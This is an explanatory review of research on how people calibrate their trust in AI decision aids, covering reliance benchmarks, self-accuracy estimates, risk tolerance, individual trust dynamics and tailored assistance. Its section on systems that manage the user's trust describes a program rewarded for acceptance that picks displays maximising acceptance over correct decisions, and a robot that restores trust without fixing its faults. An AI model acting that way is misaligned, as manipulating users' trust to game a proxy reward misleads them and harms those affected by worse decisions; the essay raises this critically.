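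Measuring loss in payoffs also prevents trivial differences in reliance from looking serious. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case in which the person's and the AI's recommendations are both uninformative. Any level of reliance between 0% and 100% then gives the same poor result, so it makes no sense to criticise the person's choice of level.

### What the benchmark requires

To calculate a benchmark for Dana, a researcher needs to know how she would decide each case without the AI, what evidence she has, and what each outcome is worth to her. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined study in which 200 participants predict whether each of 20 defendants will be re-arrested. The participants make all their predictions alone, then again with an AI, and earn $0.50 for each correct answer in the second round. The study produces 4,000 final decisions but only 20 per participant,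 so the researchers use the pooled data to estimate how often people and the AI are right.

Pooling participants' data means judging everyone by the same standard again. If most participants are as accurate as Dana, the pooled data will suggest that people should usually follow the AI when they disagree with it. Chloe, who is right 90% of the time, would then seem to rely on it too little. To set a separate benchmark for her, researchers would need many more of her decisions or some other estimate of her skill. The experimenter also chose the $0.50 payoff, which doesn't reflect the goals of a participant who mainly wants to finish quickly.

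No two real files are exactly alike, so researchers can't count how often the AI is right on a given file. They can either group similar files or treat every file as a separate kind. Guo and colleagues used the second method for the main analyses of three earlier experiments. With this method, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows who was right in every disagreement. Dana's benchmark would be 50 + 40 = 90 instead of 83, and her shortfall would include errors that no officer could have avoided. Guo and colleagues describe this benchmark as an upper bound and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases.

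In the first experiment, published by Lai and Tan in 2019, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also seeing the participants' answers. The participants were in the same position as Dana at the start of this section, and the study was unlikely to show people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

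In Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment, participants answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because participants relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did rely on it too much, but that this hurt their performance very little. Choosing poorly which of its answers to accept hurt much more. This is the clearest evidence for separating the two losses, because a researcher who saw only the excess reliance might have tried to lower everyone's trust.

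In the third experiment, from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict re-arrests, either before seeing the AI's recommendation or with it already on screen. Those who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the AI.

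Later researchers have adopted parts of this approach. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) follows Guo and colleagues in counting reliance only when the person and the AI disagree. Where its data allow, it calculates acceptance for each participant before averaging across participants. But it reports acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, without a benchmark for what each participant should have done.

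Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that the framework assumes the utilities are known and the decision problem is already settled. This objection is strongest where people don't know what they want or can't agree on what counts as a right answer. For loan applications with known outcomes, the harder problem in practice is finding out how good each officer is.

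### Estimating a person's own accuracy

Asking Dana how confident she is may not reveal whether she is better than the AI on a file. In a small study reported in *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) found that people's confidence was statistically unrelated to their accuracy. They therefore built a system to estimate a person's chance of being right on each case.

The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age, education and occupation. Each participant first made 20 predictions alone. A program turned these into simple if-then rules that imitated the participant's decisions, and the participant could correct the rules. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar past cases with known answers and applied the participant's rules to them. The share the rules got right, adjusted for how similar the cases were,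 was the estimate of how likely the participant was to be right on the new case.

The adjustment pulls the estimate towards 50% when the past cases are not very similar. Each past case has a weight w = 2/(2 + distance). A right answer counts as w + (1 − w)/2 and a wrong one as (1 − w)/2, and the estimate is the average over the ten past cases. Suppose all ten are at a distance of 2, so that w = 0.5, and the participant's rules get eight of them right. The estimate is (8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25)/10 = 65%, although the rules were right 80% of the time.

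In a test with 30 people, average estimates correlated at 0.482 with actual accuracy on 20 further cases. The estimates predicted accuracy better than self-reported confidence did, but explained only about 23% of the variation between people. With so few participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.72. The method would often fail to distinguish someone like Dana from a slightly better officer, though it might distinguish her from Chloe.

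Ma and colleagues then ran an experiment with 293 people, 289 of whom gave valid responses. The AI was right 70% of the time. The first of five groups worked alone, and the second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The third also saw the estimate of their own accuracy next to the AI's. For the fourth, the program used the estimates to decide whether to ask for the participant's answer before showing the recommendation. For the fifth, it showed only an explanation, without the recommendation, when the participant seemed more likely than the AI to be right.

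| Condition | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| Order of answers adapted to the estimates | 76.7% |
| Recommendation shown only when the AI seemed better | 75.4% |

Decision accuracy was three to five percentage points higher than when people were shown the AI's confidence. Only the adapted order gave a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level. The estimates helped mainly by making people less likely to accept wrong recommendations.

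Showing people an estimate of their own ability also created a new problem, because they had to decide how much to trust that estimate as well as the AI. Of those who saw both estimates, 23% doubted that a program could judge their ability, and 25% said they ignored the numbers. A few lost confidence when their own number was low. Ma and colleagues also warn that physicians might become too confident in their own diagnoses if the program overestimated their abilities.

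Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried instead to improve people's judgement of their own accuracy. They also objected that the earlier method, which changed the interface to steer people's choices, might compromise their autonomy. They compared three exercises, in which participants considered why their answer might be wrong, treated their answer as a bet, or received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The first and third exercises both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but participants found the first more demanding and liked it less.

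When participants then worked with an AI, calibrating their self-confidence improved their performance and reduced under-reliance, but not over-reliance. One possible reason is that people who learn their own accuracy know how often to doubt themselves but not which of the AI's answers to doubt.

Another approach is to adapt the AI's behaviour to the user's trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this on sequences of 30 decisions and found that adapting the assistance to users' reported trust reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the paper judges every user by the same standard, counting any switch to wrong advice as over-reliance.

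### Values and tolerance of risk

Someone else can measure skill and the time and effort that checking takes, but the loss L depends on what the person cares about. If people can legitimately care about different things, the right level of reliance may be subjective.

Financial advice shows why the right level of trust could plausibly differ from person to person. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a financial choice, consulted an AI and could then revise it. Market data supported several defensible rankings of the options. One investor may want steady returns while another may risk large losses for higher growth, so both may be right to respond differently to the same recommendation.

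Tolerance of risk can also change whether a person should check. The tenant with 10 at stake has an expected loss of only 0.5, which is less than the 1 she would pay for a check. But if losing 10 would leave her unable to pay for food, she may mind it as much as a richer tenant would mind losing 25. Her expected loss is then equivalent to 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, which is more than the check costs, so she should check. People buy insurance for the same reason, although it costs them more on average than it pays out.

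Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, treat differences in risk tolerance mainly as a source of error. They suggest that very risk-averse people may underuse an accurate system, while more risk-tolerant people may over-trust one that often errs. Both can happen, but a cautious person who checks an accurate system is not necessarily mistaken. She is mistaken if her caution makes her overestimate how often it errs, but if she knows the error rate and minds each error more than other people do, the right level of trust is different for her.

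*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much people disagree. It surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025. Respondents read a story in which a tenant and a landlord both consulted an AI about their rights in a dispute, and another AI then mediated in court without a human judge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits of each use outweighed the risks.

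The average was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, close to the midpoint of 3. The standard deviations were 1.13 and 1.15, a wide spread on a five-point scale. Some respondents wanted AI to take on more legal work because it was cheap, fast and, in their view, neutral. Others thought that only a human could understand the people involved. One wrote, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute." Kieslich and colleagues conclude that broad agreement is unlikely for now, and that providers should offer legal AI alongside existing services instead of replacing them.

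Some of this disagreement is about values. A respondent may want a human judge to hear her case however accurate AI becomes. Suppose AI mediation would save her 5 in time and fees, but having a machine settle her dispute is as bad for her as losing 8. She should refuse it even if it never makes a mistake, and a researcher who called her refusal under-trust would be mistaking her values for an error about the system.

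But much of the disagreement is about facts. For both uses, the risk respondents mentioned most often was that the AI would make errors. Others worried that it might not know the applicable law, while some praised it for being impossible to corrupt. Evidence could settle many of these points. Kieslich and colleagues warn that some beliefs about AI rest on fundamental misconceptions. The respondent who would never rely on AI explained that it is not always reliable, but neither are lawyers or people's own searches for the rules.

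The survey can't show how much of the spread comes from values and how much from beliefs. Considering AI fair, unbiased and trustworthy was the strongest predictor, for both uses, of saying that the benefits outweighed the risks. That suggests beliefs matter, but people who already like AI may simply rate it as fairer. All the predictors together explained only about 11% of the variation. Respondents also rated whether legal AI was worth its risks, not how far they would trust a particular system, so two people who gave the same rating might use the same system very differently.

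Even when people's values legitimately differ, a person's values don't always determine how much she should rely on AI, because someone else may bear the risk. The tenant who consults a chatbot mainly risks her own money, so her risk tolerance seems like the right standard. In AI mediation, the landlord bears the consequences too. Dana may enjoy taking risks, but that is no reason for her to accept doubtful recommendations about other people's loans. For her work, the payoffs should reflect what matters to the bank and the applicants, whose interests may conflict.

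### Whether any level of trust could be a mistake

A person can trust an AI too much or too little even if values can justify anything from complete reliance to none, because they can still be wrong about the facts or fall short of their own standards.

The clearest mistake is a false belief about accuracy. A tenant who thinks the chatbot is right 99.5% of the time, when it is really right 95% of the time, is mistaken whatever she values. An officer who cares only about making correct decisions, but overrules the system because she overestimates her own skill, is also mistaken, because by her own standard she should follow it.

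People's choices can also conflict with their stated beliefs and values. Suppose a tenant says that the chatbot is right 95% of the time and that a wrong answer would be 100 times as bad for her as the trouble of checking. If she accepts an answer without checking, she is acting as if a wrong answer would be less than 20 times as bad. Perhaps she doesn't really believe the 95%, overlooked some of the trouble of checking, or was just careless. A researcher can notice the conflict without deciding how much she ought to care about losing her flat.

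This test is stronger when it compares several decisions. Suppose someone checks when 10 is at stake but not when 100 is at stake, although the accuracy and the effort of checking are the same. No single set of values would make both choices consistent with the rule. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* who deferred more to wrong advice when more was at stake may have made this kind of mistake, although some may have doubted their own ability more when the stakes rose.

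These tests only work if researchers learn about a person's values separately from the behaviour they want to judge. If a researcher sees the tenant skip a check and concludes that she doesn't mind losing, no choice she makes could count as a mistake. Before she sees the chatbot's reply, he would need to ask her how bad a wrong answer would be for her.

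## How differently do people form trust, and what do averages hide?

Two loan officers who should trust a system equally can trust it very differently. One may have started with more faith in machines, seen a worse run of recommendations, or reacted more strongly to the same mistake. A researcher who reports only the group's average trust misses these differences and may conclude that the group is calibrated when nobody in it is.

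### Disposition, situation and experience

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the influences on trust in automation into three layers, summarised in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026). Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on circumstances such as risk and time pressure, and learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs. According to *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025), Hoff and Bashir traced differences in dispositional trust to culture, age, gender and personality.

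Suppose Ben dislikes software and expects a new lending system to be right 60% of the time, while Dana expects 85%. They differ in dispositional trust. If the bank announces that it will audit every bad loan, both may become warier, which is a change in situational trust. After a few hundred files, they may both expect about 80% because their learned trust comes from the same record. A single rating combines all three kinds of trust, so a low score doesn't show whether Ben needs more experience with the system, less pressure at work or no change.

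The layers may also affect ratings more than behaviour. Fike and colleagues review only six studies, two of which measured how behaviour changed. In one, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk lowered people's stated trust in AI advice more than their reliance on it. In the other, by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust fell more than their reliance after they saw the AI make errors.

### Can a personality test find the over-reliers?

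The evidence that stable traits explain most of the variation in how people form trust is limited, and much of it comes from studies of older automation or simulated AI. If traits did explain most of it, a bank could give its officers a questionnaire on their first day and use the results to plan.

Prior expectations are one possible reason people form trust differently. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso reported in 2015 that people who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust more when a baggage-screening aid became more or less reliable. So people who start out trusting automation won't necessarily over-trust it.

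Another candidate is need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens during a 20-minute shift. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured how often each person accepted a recommendation that wasn't the best, and called the half with the higher rates "overreliers".

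In their first experiment, with 147 people, over-reliers had a lower need for cognition (p = 0.038). At that sample size, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17, which would explain about 3% of the variation. The paper prints a coefficient of 0.41, but a correlation that large would have given a far smaller p-value. In the second experiment, with 526 people, the differences in need for cognition and openness to experience were no longer significant, while those in agreeableness and neuroticism became significant. An earlier study from the same group, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), found only marginal correlations with these traits.

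A newer trait, actively open-minded thinking, did better than the others. It measures willingness to consider other opinions, and over-reliers in the second experiment scored lower on it (p < 0.001). But Swaroop and colleagues hadn't measured it in the first experiment, and given how the other traits fared, the result needs to be replicated.

How people approached the task that day may matter more than who they are. In both experiments, over-reliers said afterwards that they had put in less effort and felt less choice about taking part. In the second experiment, the two groups differed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in effort and more than half of one in felt choice. Someone who over-relies on AI because a task about alien prescriptions bores her might still be very careful with her own mortgage.

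*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* cites research in medicine in which less experienced practitioners trusted AI more than experienced ones did. If the less experienced practitioners are also less accurate, they may be right to trust it more, since the right level of reliance depends on skill.

Culture is the least studied of these influences. Goroza and colleagues use a scheme that distinguishes dignity cultures, where people judge their worth by their own standards, from face cultures, where worth depends on harmony and hierarchy, and honour cultures, where it depends on reputation. They know of few studies that have applied the scheme to automation, and propose one with about 100 Americans. Each participant will first sort puzzle pieces alone while the program adjusts the speed until the participant catches 80%. They can then hand any share of the work to a robot that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its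 pieces in time. Equalising skill this way is a good idea because a slow sorter would otherwise delegate more without trusting the robot more. But a sample from one country can't show much about differences between countries. Average ratings are also hard to compare across countries because people may use the scales differently.

### Different trust from the same record

People can also differ in how they learn. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe this with a simple model. Each person has two running totals, α for evidence in the system's favour and β for evidence against it. Predicted trust is

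α / (α + β).

Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The two weights and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person.

Suppose Dana and Ben both start with α = 6 and β = 4, so their trust is 0.60. They watch the same system, which is right 80% of the time. Both add 2 to α after each success, but after each failure Dana adds 2 to β and Ben adds 6.

| Recommendations seen | Right | Wrong | Dana's trust | Ben's trust |
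| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

As a person gains experience with the system, their trust approaches rwˢ / (rwˢ + (1 − r)wᶠ), where r is the system's reliability. This limit is 0.80 for Dana and 0.57 for Ben. If trust is read as expected accuracy, Ben will never become calibrated, because only someone who gives successes and failures equal weight ends up at r. In Guo and Yang's data, most people gave failures more weight.

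The model also shows why experience can make trust slow to change. Suppose the system's accuracy drops to 50% after Dana's hundredth recommendation. Twenty recommendations later, her trust is still 0.74. If the drop had come after only ten recommendations, her trust would have been down to 0.60 twenty recommendations later. Guo and Yang assume that a system's ability stays constant, but Marusich and colleagues point out that settled trust is a disadvantage when that ability changes.

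Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. In each trial, participants steered the drones and checked their images for threats, helped by alerts from an imperfect detector, then reported their trust. The model estimated each person's weights from their first ten reports and the other 38 people's data, then received one new report every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. When it received a report only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

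The model fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang used a clustering program to group participants by the size of the model's error and how low their trust was, and settled on three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed roughly as the model predicted; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers", who reported low trust throughout. Four participants reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

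In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three types in a different task. Disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot, while oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. Yang worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

The types may not be distinct kinds of people, because a clustering program will divide people into groups even if they differ only by degree. Someone also counts as an oscillator partly because the model predicts her badly, but she may have been responding sensibly to something it leaves out, such as how dangerous a missed threat was. Participants may also have seen different successes and failures, since the drones' reliability was set at 70%, 80% or 90%. To show that people learn differently from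 the same evidence, an experimenter would have to give everyone an identical sequence.

### Seven days of gig driving

Real work adds complications that a simulator leaves out, such as people giving up on the system. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed 51 gig drivers in four American cities who received recommended schedules with estimated earnings. The estimates were averages of past earnings for each hour, so the "AI" was much simpler than a language model. Drivers were supposed to use the tool on seven days within two weeks and rate their trust from 1 to 5 after each, but only 33 completed all seven days.

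Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated. In the fitted model, the difference was about 0.42 points on the first day and shrank by 0.12 a day, so it had almost vanished by the fourth. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that their first day or two shaped how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. In Guo and Yang's model, however, final trust depends only on the totals, so an early failure has the same effect on it as a late one.

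Trust ratings did not significantly predict whether drivers planned to keep using the tool. Their impression of the latest estimate did. With trust held constant, the estimated chance of continuing was 0.63 on days when drivers felt they had earned at least the estimate, and 0.41 on other days. (Drivers who skipped the next day's survey counted as having stopped, so this is a measure of continued use and doesn't show whether they followed the schedule.)

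The study compared four ways of presenting the estimates. The version that gave ranges and warned that they were uncertain had the lowest average trust, at 2.77, but continued use of 0.59. The plain version had average trust of 3.16 and continued use of 0.32. A company choosing between these two by average trust would have picked the one with lower continued use among drivers.

Drop-outs can also distort the trust scores. Suppose five drivers rate the tool 4 and five rate it 2, for an average of 3. If four of the low raters leave, the average rises to 3.67, although nobody's trust has changed. *Missing Pieces* gave each driver a separate baseline, which deals with the simplest form of this problem, but it couldn't recover the ratings that unhappy drivers would have given if they had stayed. The paper suggests that some drivers left instead of reporting lower trust.

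The interviews showed no consistent pattern of use, even among drivers who saw the same version of the tool. Of three who saw the more detailed estimates, one planned her day around the schedule, one used it as a reference and one mostly ignored it. One courier, who delivered by bicycle, made little use of the tool and thought it didn't account for how he travelled. His low reliance may have been appropriate, but it would have lowered his group's average just as an irrational dislike of the tool would.

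A much larger trial, *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making* (2025), may give a clearer picture of change in real work. Its registered plan is to randomise 8,000 taxi drivers in a large Chinese city and end in February 2026.

### When the average is right and everyone is wrong

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. Two officers expect it to be right 90% of the time, and two others expect 50%. Their average estimate is 70%, but each officer is off by 20 points.

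The signed error is a person's belief minus the right level, so it is +20 for the first two officers and −20 for the others. The absolute error ignores the direction, so it is 20 for all four. Averaged over n people with beliefs bᵢ and right levels aᵢ, these are

mean signed error = Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ) / n

mean absolute error = Σ|bᵢ − aᵢ| / n.

(The right level has a subscript because it may differ between people, for instance if they handle different kinds of file.)

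| | Beliefs | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 90, 90, 50, 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the truth | 80, 80, 60, 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Everyone's trust rises by 10 points | 100, 100, 60, 60 | +10 | 20 |

A researcher who compared only average trust before and after a training course would see no benefit, even if the course had moved everyone halfway to the right level. An advertising campaign that raised everyone's trust would worsen the average signed error but not the average absolute error. Neither figure would show that the campaign had moved two officers closer to the right level and two further away. The simplest remedy is to publish each person's error, or at least the share of people who over-trust and the share who under-trust by more than a stated amount.

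Absolute error also has a weakness, because random variation in people's answers increases it. If an AI is right 70% of the time and Dana believes this, but she says 60% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday, her absolute error is 10 points each day even though her answers average 70%. Researchers who asked her only on Monday couldn't distinguish her from someone who firmly believes 60%.

Repeated measurement also separates differences between people from changes within a person. Suppose an AI's accuracy is 60% in the first week, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Chloe expects 60%, 70% and 80%, while Ben expects 80%, 70% and 60%. Their average is 70% every week, so the group seems not to react to the AI, even though Chloe's expectations match its accuracy and Ben's move in the opposite direction. If they were surveyed only in the second week, their answers would be identical. All the variation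 in this example is within people, because both have the same average over the three weeks. If Chloe had expected 60% every week and Ben 80%, all of it would have been between them.

Even if people who trust the AI more also accept more of its advice, raising one person's trust might not make her accept more. The people with high trust may be less skilled and accept more advice because they need more help. To test whether trust itself affects acceptance, researchers would have to change a person's trust and watch what she does.

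### Fitting help to the person

If some people trust AI too much and others too little, the same help can't suit all of them. Telling the four officers to be more careful would help the two who expect 90% and harm the two who expect 50%.

In 2020, Okamura and Yamada tried an early way of helping individuals calibrate their trust. Their program tracked whether people handed a drone inspection to the automation or did it by hand, and displayed a cue when these choices suggested that their trust was miscalibrated. Marusich and colleagues report that such cues can help people adjust their trust when a system changes. To identify which choices are mistakes, the program needs a rough estimate of how good both the person and the automation are at the task. *Adjust for Trust* instead tests a method that adapts to the trust users report, using one AI that stated its confidence correctly and one that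 was overconfident.

Swaroop and colleagues tailored help to each person's rate of over-reliance. Their method uses probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gives a wrong answer. In the first experiment, two probes predicted with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the half that over-relied more, and adding response times or personality scores didn't improve the prediction. Easy probes worked better than hard ones because even careful people sometimes accept wrong advice on a hard question.

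In the second experiment, people received a random mix of assistance until they had answered two probes, which took about six minutes. Those who had over-relied then saw the AI's recommendation when the AI was certain and worked alone when it wasn't. The others nearly always saw the recommendation first. The exception was easy questions where the AI was certain, which they had to answer before seeing the recommendation. The researchers compared this policy with three others and scored everyone by how many points their accuracy was above or below the AI's.

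| Assistance after the probes | Everyone | Over-reliers | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to the person | +4 | +3 | +5 |
| Fitted to the opposite group | +3 | −3 | +8 |
| Recommendation always shown first | +4 | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | 0 | −10 | +9 |

On average, people did no better with fitted assistance than when they always saw the recommendation first (first column). This average hides a statistically significant gain of 6 points among over-reliers. The others did 4 points worse, which could have been chance.

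The gain for over-reliers is probably larger than an ordinary system could achieve. In this experiment, the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the fitted policy hid every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to accept one. Steyvers and colleagues found that real models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much less well. The policy also may not have made over-reliers' trust better calibrated. They made fewer mistakes because they saw less bad advice, but they might have accepted bad advice as readily as before if they had seen it.

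Zana Buçinca and Krzysztof Gajos, who both worked on this study, have also used reinforcement learning to choose which kind of support to give people. A program tries different kinds and learns which lead to better decisions. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release about their research, people with support optimised for accuracy made significantly better decisions in both experiments than people who always received the answers. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

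### Unstable estimates

A person's rate of over-reliance is hard to estimate from a few questions. Someone who accepts 30% of wrong recommendations has a 51% chance of accepting at least one of two probes. Someone who accepts 70% has only a 49% chance of accepting both. So whichever rule the program uses, it will misjudge about half of one of these groups. Two probes can work well only if most people accept either nearly all wrong recommendations or almost none. The 92% figure may also be too high, because the over-reliance rate the probes had to predict seems to have included people's answers to the probes themselves.

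More probes would help, but each one is a deliberate error. If a bank adds 10 probes to 100 ordinary recommendations, 80 of which are right, its officers see a system that is right 80 times in 110, or 73% of the time. An officer who keeps careful count will trust the system too little on real files. The bank would also have to build its probes from old applications, since a wrong recommendation on a current one could lead an officer to wrongly deny someone a loan.

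The rate can also change. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found that it was stable within a single session, but Swaroop and colleagues expect it to vary with the task and the day, so they want to measure it each time. The assistance they gave seems to have changed it. Among people classed as not over-relying, those given the random mix accepted 18% of wrong recommendations in the second half of the session, while those given the fitted assistance accepted 41%. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that six minutes of mixed assistance was too short for participants to learn to check the AI's answers. In the first experiment, where everyone had ten minutes of it, the rate was 22% under every policy. A program meant to prevent over-reliance may therefore cause it if it classifies people only once.

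### Profiling

An employer would want a record of who over-relies on AI for reasons other than helping people. If the bank used the probes to decide promotions, officers would have good reason to watch for them and reject advice they would otherwise accept, so the probes would no longer measure ordinary behaviour.

Judging people by their group instead of measuring them individually would be worse. Suppose 60% of officers from one country over-rely on AI and 40% from another do. A program that assumed everyone from the first country over-relies and everyone from the second is careful would be wrong about 40% of them, even though a 20-point difference between countries would be large. A program that sorted people by a trait that explains 3% of the variation would do little better than guessing at random.

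### Systems that manage the user's trust

A program that learns how to correct people's trust can also learn how to exploit it. Suppose the lending system is right on 80 of 100 files, and the program can choose between two displays. With the first, Dana accepts everything and gets 80 decisions right. With the second, she accepts 75 of the 80 right recommendations and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 75 + 15 = 90 decisions right. A program rewarded for correct decisions will choose the second display, but one rewarded for acceptance will choose the first, and its vendor could truthfully advertise that it had raised acceptance from 80% to 100%.

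Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot that detects an unexpected fall in its owner's trust could use "trust recovery strategies" to regain it. That might be reasonable if her trust fell because of one unlucky error. But if the robot has become less reliable, she is right to trust it less, and regaining her trust without repairing the robot would make her trust less well calibrated. The robot should therefore check its recent performance before trying to restore her trust.

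The bank can reward correct decisions only after it learns which loans were repaid, which may take years, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Acceptance of the advice can be measured immediately, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to reward that instead, especially when nobody can later check whether the advice was right.

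## Can trust be calibrated when there is no agreed right answer?

To say that someone trusts a chatbot too much, a researcher needs some account of what good advice would have been. A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, but a woman who asks a chatbot whether to move closer to her parents may never find out whether its advice was right. Her friends could disagree about the advice even if they knew how everything turned out.

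### What the usual measures assume

The usual measures of reliance assume that someone knows which recommendations were right, that a person's goals stay the same while she uses the system, and that she chooses from a fixed list of options. Dana's test on 100 old applications meets all three conditions, because the bank knows the right decisions, its goal stays the same, and Dana can only approve or refuse.

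Studies often give people as few options as Dana had. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found that 40% used tasks in which people either follow a recommendation or don't. None of the papers explained how to calculate appropriate trust for other kinds of decision, such as estimating a price.

Prices are a fairly easy case because there is a right answer, even if thousands of answers are possible. Suppose Dana values a house at $260,000, an AI values it at $300,000, and she settles on $280,000, halfway between them. If the house sells for $290,000, she should have moved three-quarters of the way toward the AI's value. With enough sales, a researcher could work out how far she should usually move.

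### Small worlds and large worlds

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits "small-world" problems and that researchers misapply it to "large-world" ones. In a small-world problem, people can list everything that might happen and what would follow from each choice. They may not know the probabilities, but they could find them out, as a bank could by measuring a new system's error rate. In a large-world problem, people can't list all the possibilities, and they may not have settled what they want. Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie the standard theory of rational choice, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory outside small worlds.

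Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. It is shorter, so she takes it, but it has no trees for shelter. She slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her choice counts as appropriate reliance because she followed a tool that was right, but that doesn't show whether she decided well.

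Part of the problem is that the tool answered a narrower question than the one she faced. Calibrated trust can allow for this if it is specific to each topic, since she could trust the tool about distance but not about shelter. But that doesn't settle whether distance or shelter matters more, or whether she should be choosing between the two paths at all. Suppose we rate each option's drawbacks by her own standards, and the left path gets 4, the right path gets 6, and waiting under the trees until the fog clears gets 2. If a researcher offers her only the two paths, she gets a perfect score by going left, even though waiting was the best option.

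Benk and Sokol therefore distinguish between choosing a path, choosing how to decide, and working out which goals and options to consider. Relying on an AI is one way to decide, which they take from a list of eight strategies by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The list also includes following a rule and proceeding in small steps. A hiker proceeding in small steps might walk 200 metres down the left path and turn back if it looked exposed. She would need to trust the tool much less, because its mistakes would do her less harm.

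### Advice that changes what people want

An AI can also change the preferences a researcher would use to judge its advice. Suppose Ben is choosing a pension fund. He scores a steady fund 9 out of 10 for safety and 3 for growth, and a growth fund 3 for safety and 9 for growth. Safety makes up 70% of his overall score before he talks to a chatbot and 30% afterwards.

| Ben's priorities | Steady fund | Growth fund |
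| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the conversation | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| After the conversation | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The chatbot recommends the growth fund and Ben accepts. His reliance on the chatbot is appropriate given his new priorities, but counts as over-reliance under his old ones.

Ben's old priorities aren't necessarily the right standard. Benk and Sokol note that researchers who study decision aids have long held that people often form their preferences while deciding. Ben may have cared less about safety once he realised that he won't retire for thirty years, or the chatbot's flattery may have made him feel bold. Asking people about their goals before they see the advice works well for a tenant who just wants to keep her flat. In Ben's case, it would record the change without showing whether it was an improvement.

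### The case for specifying the problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't say anyone decided badly unless they first specify the decision problem. (The paper appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.) Participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes, how the information they see relates to those outcomes, and how the researchers will score them. They have been told enough if a perfectly rational person could work out the best choice from the same information.

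This standard judges a decision by its expected loss, not by how things turn out. In one example, participants see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, the nuisance of carrying an umbrella counts as a loss of 1, and getting soaked counts as a loss of 5. Going without has an expected loss of 1.5, so people should take the umbrella, and that decision is still right if the day stays dry. But if nobody told participants how bad getting soaked is, some might reasonably put that loss at 2. Their expected loss without an umbrella is then 0.6, so they should leave it at home.

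Hullman and colleagues also imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. Participants know that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. They also see a confidence figure, but its description is ambiguous. The imagined researchers find that people who see explanations follow more wrong advice, and they conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

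Suppose the model is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, it correctly predicts 8 delays and wrongly predicts 18, so only 31% of its predicted delays are real. If 50 in 100 are delayed, 80% of its predicted delays are real. If both kinds of error are equally bad, participants should ignore the model's warnings in the first case and act on them in the second, but they can't tell which case they are in because they don't know what share of flights are delayed.

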